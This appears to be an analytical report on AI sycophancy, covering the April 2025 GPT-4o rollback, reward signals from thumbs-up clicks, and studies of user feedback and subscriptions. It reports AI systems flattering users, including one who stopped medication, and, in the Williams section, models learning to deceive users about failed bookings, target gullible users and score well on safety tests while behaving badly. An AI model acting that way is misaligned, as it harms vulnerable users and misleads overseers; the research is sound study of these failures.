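According to OpenAI, the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users began complaining right away. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) recounts a more worrying case, in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

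Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The accounts differ on what users got instead. OpenAI described it as an earlier version with more balanced responses. The Times identified it as GG, an update from late March that was itself sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had posted that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering and annoying, and GG was one of them. The Times reported that OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. OpenAI mentioned neither the version names nor this trade-off in its two explanations.

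The problem may predate GG. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts from ChatGPT's main Reddit forum. Posts about using ChatGPT for mental health support, or about becoming attached to it, began to increase shortly after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. A monitoring method they propose would have detected the increase by October of that year. People who post on Reddit are not typical users, and they post about what they find noteworthy. OpenAI's own usage study, which Dai and colleagues cite, classed only 1.9% of messages as companionship or social and emotional matters. Still, if the Reddit trend reflects a real one among users, the rollback reversed only the latest part of it.

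### How thumbs-up clicks tipped the balance

OpenAI's account is the main source for the technical cause. In the last stage of training, called reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI's signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave) and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes the resulting model.

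The April update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

This can happen without anyone touching the primary signal, as an example with invented numbers shows. A user asks about a poor business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on expected thumbs-up clicks, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If clicks carry a share *w* of the total weight, the two answers score

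candid: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*

flattering: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The flattering answer scores higher than the candid one once *w*, the weight on pleasing the user, exceeds one third. Suppose that *w* starts at zero and two separate changes each raise it by 0.2. Either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.74 to 0.66, but together they put the flattering answer ahead by 0.72 to 0.68. Engineers who tested each change separately would therefore have missed the problem.

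OpenAI has not published the weights it actually used, and it called its explanation an early assessment. It also said that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as saying that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. The Times is blunter, blaming the excessive weight given to exchanges that users liked. The thumbs data is therefore the best-supported cause, but probably not the only one.

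### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, covered maths, coding, chat performance and personality, among other things. None of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec prohibited it and its competitor Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly tested for harm done by malicious users, a group that doesn't include people who want praise for their business plans.

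The A/B test had a different weakness. OpenAI says the test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Because OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up clicks, a test that counted them was likely to favor the update. The hands-on testing was the only check reasonably independent of users' clicks, and the only one that raised a concern.

### Williams and colleagues' simulated users

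*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had already demonstrated this danger in small models trained on feedback from simulated users. The main model, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had been through safety training and almost always behaved well at the start. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the latest version of the model, then trained it towards the best-rated ones and away from the worst-rated ones.

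They chose four situations in which they expected ratings to mislead.

| Situation | Why a bad reply can earn a good rating | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | The user wants encouragement in a harmful habit | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Help with a booking | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see this | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
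| Advice on a risky choice | The user enjoys the risky choice at first and rates later replies more highly | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | The user likes agreement | Agree with even the most extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued.

Many real users would give a thumbs-down to a therapist who recommended drugs, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population in which only some users were "gameable", meaning that they rewarded harmful replies. The model received a short profile of each user, which portrayed gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else proper advice. It still did so in versions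 where the profiles did not call anyone gullible. This behavior earns the highest total reward because each group gets the replies it rates well. An assistant that remembers past conversations has similar clues about its users.

The researchers tried two remedies. The first mixed ordinary safety training data into every round. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when the safety data made up 75% of the total. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. In the second, another language model vetoed harmful conversations before they were used in training. This often helped, but no variant worked reliably across the four situations. In the booking task, the veto stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to discourage users from booking at all, for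 instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The standard tests often failed to flag even the models trained without any remedy, and with 2% gameable users the scores were no worse than before training.

These users were all simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. The profiles also made gameable users easier to spot than they would be in ordinary chats. The models are tiny by today's standards, although the same problem appeared in other open models with up to 27 billion parameters. However, the problem can arise even if only a small minority of users reward replies that are bad for them.

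HH was easier to catch than a more selective version would be, because it flattered everybody, including people who found this ridiculous and posted screenshots. If a version flattered only the 2% of users who welcomed it, hardly anyone would complain. If those users became 10% more likely to come back and nothing changed for the rest, the overall return rate would go up by about 0.2%, which would count in the version's favour in an A/B test.

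### Meta's experiments with real users

Two papers from Meta have since used data from real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Meta's assistant partly on "love" reactions, the heart emoji users can add to a reply. They trained a reward model to predict hearts and added it to the usual rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, and each answered at least a million prompts in a live A/B test.

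The version with the heaviest weighting got 28% more hearts, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. A more moderate version got 9.7% more hearts and lost 4% in helpfulness. These percentages make the effect on users sound larger than it was, because only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart, so a 28% increase is about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The model's behavior changed more noticeably. It became bubblier and started saying goodbye for no reason, because users often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant chat. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions, whereas HH was too eager to keep people talking. Training for approval evidently doesn't always make conversations longer, and its effect depends on when people click.

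The paper also reports that new users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up clicks, the figure was 5%. These are correlations, and people who already like a product both click more and stay longer. Still, these figures would give a product manager a decent business case for training on thumbs-up clicks.

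*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Although engagement was the stated goal, the team concluded that predictions of user reactions were unsuitable as a direct training reward. People tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and thanks are common, and the team reports that this reproduced ChatGPT's sycophancy problem. It now uses these predictions only to help rank candidate replies when selecting training data.

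Version 12 also showed that pushing too hard for engagement can reduce it. According to the reward model trained on user traffic, version 12 beat its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual 50–65%. But in the live test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%, whereas version 11 had raised it by 18.2%. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning sign that the chatbot has learned to score well on the reward model instead of pleasing users. The live tests lasted only seven days, so they provide little evidence about longer-term effects.

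### Whether flattery was good business

OpenAI chose HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o, partly because users were more likely to come back to it daily than to the other candidates. It withdrew HH within days despite that advantage, which it would not have done if it cared only about getting users to come back in the short term.

One explanation is that the extra visits would not have lasted. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, admits the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This explanation is plausible, since the appeal of Kirk and colleagues' relationship-seeking model shrank over a month of use. But HH was fully live for only a few days, so its effect on subscriptions over six months is unknown.

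The other explanation is that OpenAI was protecting its reputation. The people who complained were its most vocal users, while the A/B test had sampled users at random. Quite possibly most people still liked HH, but a minority made it too embarrassing to keep. In that case, the market corrected only the flattery that was obvious enough to mock. GG, which was less blatant, became the default again for hundreds of millions of people. Similarly, participants in the goodbye experiments punished possessive farewells but not the fear-of-missing-out hook.

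The harm from the milder flattery is hard to measure. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died, including Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents are suing OpenAI. Reporters had no comparison group, and the cases can't be attributed to one version of the model. OpenAI and MIT had surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month, and found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though unhappy people may simply chat more. Either way, a company that judges its product by how often people come back will count some of its most troubled users as successes.

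OpenAI didn't necessarily profit from heavier use, since heavy users on a flat subscription pay no more and cost more to serve. The evidence supports a weaker commercial explanation, in which the company wanted people to come back, treated return visits and thumbs-up ratings as signs of usefulness, and trusted those signs over staff who had talked to the model. This explanation doesn't require anyone at OpenAI to have wanted a flattering model.

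Haste may also have contributed. Georgetown Law cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had sharply cut the time and resources for safety testing that same month. More time would have helped OpenAI build a sycophancy test, but it might not have changed the final decision, because the testers had already raised their concern.

### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B results look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It also planned to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. By August 2025, it had reported changing how it uses feedback, but it didn't explain how.

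Georgetown Law's brief, published three months after the rollback, found that OpenAI had released no technical details of its fixes and had arranged no independent check of them. The best later evidence also comes from OpenAI, whose *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a training reward for GPT-5, the model that replaced GPT-4o as the default in August. On a fixed set of prompts, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o (lower is better). In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

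So OpenAI did add sycophancy tests to its process, and the model improved on them. The GPT-4o in the comparison was the version in use after the rollback, so the comparison also shows how much had been left to fix. The traffic figures are more convincing than the results on fixed prompts, because a model trained against a sycophancy score should do well on a similar test. But they are averages over a random sample of replies, and Williams and colleagues' experiments show how an average can hide a small group of users who get much worse treatment. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the outside reviewer thezvi thought that the standard GPT-5 had improved on sycophancy but that it "still isn't great".

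OpenAI later extended its testing to related problems. It worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update launched in October 2025, and reported 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards for sensitive conversations. Commercial pressure continued, however. That same month, Turley told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, in a message that linked to a target for more daily users. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, says more and more AI companies appeared to be moving back towards warmer, more human-like personalities that autumn.

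Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI would now hold back a popular model because its testers had a bad feeling about it, since the public seldom hears about launches that don't happen. Low sycophancy scores don't settle the question either, because a stubborn model can also earn them. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tested quick fixes such as system prompts that warn a model against deferring to the user, the kind of fix OpenAI used on the Sunday night. These made models defer less to users, but also made them less willing to accept well-supported information from other sources. The two effects were closely correlated, at 0.87 for the leading commercial models and 0.90 for open ones. GPT-5's improvement came from training and may not have this side effect, but OpenAI's published sycophancy scores can't rule it out.

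## Experiments on whether users reward agreement or checking

OpenAI's A/B test of April 2025 showed that users came back more often to a flattering model, but it couldn't show how the flattery affected their judgement. Experiments can measure both. If people prefer an assistant that agrees with them and also think less carefully after using it, a company that follows their preferences will encourage them to rely on it less critically, even if no one plans to. Similarly, if people dislike designs that make them think before they accept an answer, a company that listens to them may remove those designs.

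### How often models take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They counted how often a reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, using three sets of prompts:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice. Human advisers endorsed the person's action in 39% of cases, and the models' rate was 48% higher.
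- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their conduct in a dispute. The forum had blamed the poster every time, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.
- 6,560 statements about doing something potentially harmful, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work. The models endorsed 47%.

The paper's main result is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did (50% in an earlier version). That figure matches the simple average of 48, 51 and 47, so it seems to be a gap in percentage points rather than a proportional increase. On the advice questions, models would then have endorsed about 87% of actions and humans 39%.

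The rates cover only replies that took an explicit stand, which the median model did on 885 of the 3,027 advice questions. Cheng and colleagues chose Reddit posts where the forum had condemned the poster, so that test could detect only errors in the poster's favor. A model that was merely bad at judging disputes would also have got many of these posts wrong. Still, the models leaned the same way on all three sets.

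### What agreement does to people in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute from the Reddit forum and read either GPT-4o's reply, which took their side, or a rewritten reply that took the forum's side. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of live chat with a model that either supported or opposed them. The table shows how ratings differed between the supportive and critical replies.

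| Participants' rating | Imagined dispute | Live chat about a real one |
|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the reply | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in its moral integrity | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

The measure of willingness to repair combined three statements, about apologising, doing something to make things better and changing one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and half of those who had received a supportive reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

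In the remaining experiment, which bears on trust dampening, Cheng and colleagues told some of the 801 participants that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants who thought the reply came from an AI trusted it less and rated it lower, but it changed their view of the dispute just as much. Lowering trust in the source therefore may not be enough to make people more careful with what it tells them.

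These results are weaker evidence about business incentives than they appear, because the supportive model was compared with a harshly critical one. According to the 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues instructed the critical model in the live chat to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People unsurprisingly preferred the supportive model, and no company is choosing between those two products. Nobody established who had been at fault in the real conflicts either, so some of the participants who felt more in the right may have been correct. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison. They add that participants often took neutral replies as approval, which makes such a comparison hard to build.

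### Agreement compared with neutrality

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) built a neutral assistant for *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, a study that Cheng and one of her co-authors, Lee, also worked on. Because models tend to agree with users, they had GPT-4o write a reply, then used a second request to the model to remove any validating language.

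In the main study, 1,364 US adults were divided among four groups: a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one, one that challenged them, and no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks on topics where approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

People who used the sycophantic assistant felt more understood by it than people who used the neutral one did, and this feeling grew over the three weeks even though the assistant remembered nothing between sessions. They became nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to friends and family. They were also a little less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 on a seven-point scale, against 5.70 in the neutral group). They didn't spend less time with others, and their general mood was no different.

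The difference in satisfaction, a fifth of a point, is small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure. But this kind of harm is troubling because it could help the business, by making the assistant more attractive if friends seem slightly more tiring by comparison. In a separate study of 592 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic assistant led participants to expect that making a friend or relative understand them would take more effort.

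The same team also let 500 people try all three styles, unlabelled, and pick the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. So most users rewarded agreement even when a neutral assistant was available, though they had only three exchanges with each assistant before choosing.

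In an additional study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with the sycophantic assistant did not make people blame the other party in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral assistant did. These outcomes differ slightly from those Cheng and colleagues measured, but some of the large effects in the earlier experiments may have come from the critical model changing people's minds rather than the supportive one confirming their views.

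### Why agreement feels like evidence

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows how an assistant could mislead even a perfectly logical user without telling them anything false.

Suppose she is trying to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. She gives a 60% chance to "even numbers rising by two" and 40% to "any even numbers", which is the true rule. (These percentages are invented.) She tells the assistant her favourite theory and asks for another example. An unbiased assistant picks at random from all sequences that fit the true rule. Nine times out of ten, say, it gives her a sequence like 8, 2, 14, and she drops her theory.

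A sycophantic assistant picks an example that fits what she said, such as 8, 10, 12. Her theory predicts a sequence like this every time, and the true rule predicts one only a tenth of the time. If she thinks the example was an unbiased draw, she should now believe her theory with probability

0.6 × 1 / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 0.94.

After a second such example she reaches 99%. Every example fit the rule, and her only mistake in reasoning was about how the assistant chose them.

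Batista and Griffiths also prove that a whole population of such users learns nothing on average. Write *p*(*h*) for the probability a user gives to theory *h*, and assume that users state each theory about as often as they believe it. The assistant then produces example *d* with overall probability Σ *p*(*d*|*h*)*p*(*h*), summed over all the theories. This is also the denominator in Bayes' rule, which users apply to update their beliefs. The two cancel, and the average belief in *h* after the conversation is

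Σ *p*(*d*|*h*)*p*(*h*) = *p*(*h*), summed over all possible examples.

In the invented case, 64 of 100 users would see a sequence rising by two and go up to 94%, while the other 36 would see something else and drop to zero. The average would still be 60%, so individual users would become far more certain without the group getting any closer to the truth.

In one experiment, 557 people tried over three rounds to guess the rule behind 2, 4, 6 (all the numbers had to be even) with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The versions of the chatbot differed in how they chose further examples.

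| How the chatbot behaved | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Examples that contradicted the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Examples that confirmed the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot behaved much like the one told to confirm. People who used it were one-fifth as likely to find the rule as people who saw random examples, and they ended up slightly more confident. A fifth version, told to make the user feel intelligent, had a success rate of 11.8%, a little better than the ordinary one. One prediction was not clearly supported, because the difference in success between confirming and contradicting examples was not statistically significant. The task is also an artificial puzzle with nothing at stake.

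Random examples helped the most people, but they left participants much less sure, on average, than when they started. Losing confidence is the right response to seeing one's theory fail, but it is unlikely to feel like good service.

### Advice that helped despite the flattery

The experiments so far compare one assistant with another. Someone deciding whether to use an assistant also needs to know how she would have done without it, and the best evidence on this is fairly reassuring.

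Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, most of which involved real money. The decisions included investing, forecasting, estimating a tax bill and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided on their own or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. If the chatbot simply encouraged people to follow their leanings, those leaning in opposite directions should have moved further apart.

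They moved closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap between them. On tasks with a correct answer, people who had talked to the chatbot also made smaller errors, by 0.12 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% predicted the chatbot would drive people apart.

The chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, was not especially frank, as 62% of the arguments it raised favoured the user's initial leaning. But users had probably thought less about the other 38%.

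Conlon and Schwardmann then told the chatbot to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning. The share of supporting arguments rose to 77%, and the convergence seen with the ordinary chatbot almost disappeared. On average, people were no more polarised than if they had decided alone. They were also more certain of their decisions than people who had used the ordinary chatbot, which fits Batista and Griffiths' account.

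Users did not reward the extra agreement. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and slightly less enjoyable, by less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, though this difference could be chance. For a random 1% of participants, a later conversation depended on this choice, so it is better evidence than a stated intention.

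This seems to conflict with the claim by Cheng and colleagues that market forces are unlikely to fix sycophancy on their own. Part of the explanation is probably the subject matter. People who want the right answer about tax have less use for encouragement than people who have just fallen out with a sister, and Conlon and Schwardmann themselves say that sycophancy may do more damage in matters closer to a person's identity. Another part is that their experiment added agreement to a chatbot that already agreed a lot, and never tested one that agreed less. The two results are compatible if users like a moderate amount of agreement and find more of it tiresome, much as participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial preferred a half dose of relationship-seeking to a full one.

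Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have found the level of agreement users like best. When the researchers sent the same opening messages to 54 other models, every one favoured the user's side, and there has been no significant trend since 2024. This is reassuring for anyone who feared a race towards ever more flattery, but users may still like more agreement than is best for their decisions. The experiment could not determine whether they do.

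### Making people think before they accept an answer

Cognitive forcing means designing a tool so that people have to think before they can accept its advice, for instance by asking for their own answer first. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that these designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing people an explanation of the AI's recommendation. But people tended to trust and like a system less when they performed better with it. The designs also helped people who enjoy thinking hard more than they helped others.

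A company that chose its design by user ratings would therefore tend to drop the forcing. The 2021 tools gave recommendations on preset decisions, and users weren't paying for them and couldn't switch to a rival, so the result is weak evidence of how many customers a modern assistant would lose by keeping it.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, took a different approach and paid people to think. They start from a model in which a person can accept the AI's answer or work out her own, which costs effort. Let *P*(AI) and *P*(H) be the chances that the AI and the human are right, *λ* the cost of the effort, *γ* the reward for a correct decision and *β* the penalty for a wrong one. She does best to accept whenever

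*P*(AI) ≥ *P*(H) − *λ*/(*γ* + *β*).

With invented numbers, if the reward and penalty add up to 10 pence and avoiding the effort is worth 2 pence to her, she should accept any answer from an AI that is up to 20 percentage points less reliable than she is. She does this knowing how reliable the AI is, because checking would not earn her enough to justify the effort.

The model also applies when part of the penalty for a mistake falls on someone else. *β* is then smaller for the person deciding, so she will sensibly accept an even worse AI. A bonus for correct answers that people work out themselves removes the distortion if it equals *λ*/*P*(H). If she is right 80% of the time, the bonus is 2.5 pence.

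In the experiment, 180 people had five minutes to identify the objects in up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, then chose whether to accept the answer or identify the object themselves. One group earned 6 pence per correct answer. The second earned 3 pence, plus another 3 pence if they had solved the image themselves. The third earned 3 pence, plus a 6-pence bonus available only on images where the AI was unsure. The table gives the share of images on which people accepted the AI's answer outright.

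| Type of image | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus only where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans usually do better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Both do about equally well | 48.5% | 17.7% | 32.4% |
| The AI usually does better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Overall | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |

The overall figures exaggerate the effect. Holstein and colleagues gave more weight to participants whose behaviour varied less, so the 13.0% figure is lower than the rate for any of the three types of image. A plain average of the rows gives about 48%, 21% and 33%.

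The bonuses reduced reliance most on images where the AI was better than people. Acceptance fell by 21 to 44 percentage points on those images, which is underreliance, compared with 7 to 9 points on images where people were better. The underreliance did less damage than it might have because many participants cheated. They chose to solve an image themselves, typed in the answer the AI had just given them and collected the bonus. With a bonus on every image, 45% of behaviour followed this pattern.

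Bonuses hardly changed overall accuracy, which was 64.3% without a bonus, 63.2% with a bonus on every image and 65.3% with the targeted bonus. The targeted bonus did raise accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3% on images where humans were better, so it directed effort usefully there. But it was more mentally demanding, and people completed fewer images. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images completed gives roughly 15 correct answers per person with the targeted bonus, compared with 16 without a bonus.

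An employer who cares about expensive mistakes might accept that exchange. The seller of an assistant seems to have less reason to, since it would be paying customers to use the product more slowly. Holstein and colleagues suggest that somebody might pay in medical diagnosis and legal review, because organisations there already record individual decisions and can later see which were right.

### How Claude users rated conversations that could mislead them

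Paid volunteers may not behave like people with real problems. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would give users false beliefs, lead them to value judgements that weren't really their own, or lead them to act against their values. Another copy of Claude read the conversations so that no researcher had to see private chats.

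Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates that they occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. In one pattern, over 50 to 100 exchanges, users asked Claude for word-for-word romantic messages, and Claude told them how many hours to wait before sending them. In these cases Claude was responding to users' requests for what to say, not pushing them.

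Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline.

Approval fell below the baseline when users seemed to have adopted a value judgement or taken an action that wasn't really their own. Some people who had sent messages Claude had drafted wrote that they regretted it instantly. But people who had taken on false beliefs and appeared to act on them still rated their conversations favourably. They may never find out that they were wrong and so have no reason to change their rating, whereas someone who sends an ex-partner a bad message usually realises the mistake within the day.

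People who rate their chats are not typical users, and the comparison isn't like for like. A baseline that includes failed coding requests, for instance, would get thumbs-down clicks for reasons unrelated to flattery. But these are the clicks companies collect. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that its developers had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher.

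### From a rating to a renewed subscription

None of these experiments measured whether users kept paying. The 13% increase in Cheng and colleagues' live chat experiment is a difference of about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, on a question about future use that participants answered minutes after a single conversation. No known method converts that difference into a churn rate.

Two of the studies recorded whether participants stayed to the end, which is a bit closer to retention. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, about 84% of people with an assistant completed all 12 sessions, and the completion rate was not significantly higher with the sycophantic assistant than with the neutral or challenging one. Participants were paid, with a bonus for finishing, which could easily hide a difference that would appear among real customers. In Batista and Griffiths' puzzle, people were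 most likely to leave early when the chatbot showed them random examples, although this was its most informative version. Of that group, 16.1% left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. That is only about 18 people against two, in a five-minute task, but it is at least a measure of behaviour.

A subscription also covers much more than personal advice. Someone who pays for an assistant mainly to write code may not care how it responds to questions about a family argument. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, running the chatbot on GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o made people 5.6 percentage points more likely to want to use it again, an increase nearly four times the size of the drop caused by extra sycophancy. If that holds for paying customers, a company would keep more of them by making its model better than by making it more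 agreeable.

A direct test would need far more people than these researchers had. Suppose agreement cut monthly churn from 5% to 4%, as in the invented example at the start. An experimenter would need about 6,700 subscribers on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this within a month at the usual standard of significance. Cheng and colleagues had about 400 people in each group of their live-chat experiment. A company with millions of subscribers could easily run the test, but it would have to run for longer than a month to include the people who regret the advice later.

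The short studies do predict quite well what happens when a company trains or selects its models on quick reactions. Users who give a thumbs-up are also judging a reply within minutes, before they know how the advice will turn out. So a company that relies on these ratings can end up favouring agreement even if agreement never earns it an extra month's subscription.

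## ChatGPT subscriptions and the return of GPT-4o for paying users

A ChatGPT Plus subscriber pays $20 a month however much she uses it. Extra use adds to OpenAI's computing bill without bringing in more revenue from her, so the company should want her to get her answer and leave. For that reason, a flat subscription seems like the safest way to charge for an assistant.

In August 2025, Heath interviewed Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, for The Verge (*The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*). Turley said that OpenAI had no "particular incentive" to maximise the time people spend in the product, because ChatGPT is free and people who like it subscribe. "There's no other angle there," he added. He contrasted this with social media, where he thinks business incentives conflict with doing the right thing.

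A company that relies on subscriptions has no reason to copy a companion app's clingy goodbye message if it brings in only three more messages, but the company does need its subscribers to renew.

### What a flat fee still rewards

In the podcast interview *Nick Turley*, the day before GPT-5 launched, Turley told Rachitsky that OpenAI doesn't care how long people spend in the product. But he called retention "the thing we look at", and he was pleased when people were still using ChatGPT three months later. He also quoted the saying "Show me the incentive and I'll show you the outcome", which applies to retention as much as to time spent.

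Heavier use can pay for itself if it makes people less likely to cancel. Take the invented subscriber from the earlier example, who is worth $200 at a margin of $10 a month and 5% churn. Suppose a chattier assistant leads her to use it more, at an extra computing cost of $1 a month. The margin falls to $9, and the company breaks even if churn falls to 4.5%, since 9/0.045 = 200. In general, if the margin is *m*, the extra cost is *k*, and churn changes from *c* to *c′*, the heavier use pays when

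*c′*/*c* < 1 − *k*/*m*.

So a habit that uses up a tenth of the margin has to prevent more than a tenth of the cancellations.

The fee also depends partly on use. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), free and paid access differed in how much people could use the model. Free users who reached their limit were switched to a smaller model, Plus subscribers had much higher limits, and Pro subscribers, who pay $200 a month, had none. Someone who comes to rely on ChatGPT all day therefore has a reason to start paying for Plus, and perhaps later to move to Pro at ten times the price.

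Most ChatGPT users don't pay. Turley told Heath that ChatGPT had about 20 million subscribers, when it had 700 million weekly users, and described the free users as a funnel. If one more free user in 1,000 started paying $20 a month out of habit, OpenAI would gain about 680,000 subscribers and nearly $14 million a month. Turley also said in the interview that OpenAI was exploring a commission on purchases, and the company has since put adverts on its free and cheaper plans.

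### Why people stay

Turley told Rachitsky that roughly a third of the improvement in ChatGPT's retention came from better models, including their personality. About another third came from new capabilities such as search and memory, and the rest came from ordinary product work, such as letting people use ChatGPT without logging in.

Much of this is useful. Search, for example, lets ChatGPT answer questions about recent events, which it often couldn't do before. Memory also helps, because an assistant that knows a user's job, allergies and current projects can give her better answers. But a rival's assistant seems worse at first because she has to explain everything again, so she may stay with ChatGPT even when the rival would suit her better. When Heath asked why well-funded competitors had not slowed ChatGPT's growth, Turley mentioned memory and personalisation, along with search and people's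 belief that they were using the smartest model available. His answer is weak evidence about switching, since a product can grow quickly while also losing users to rivals.

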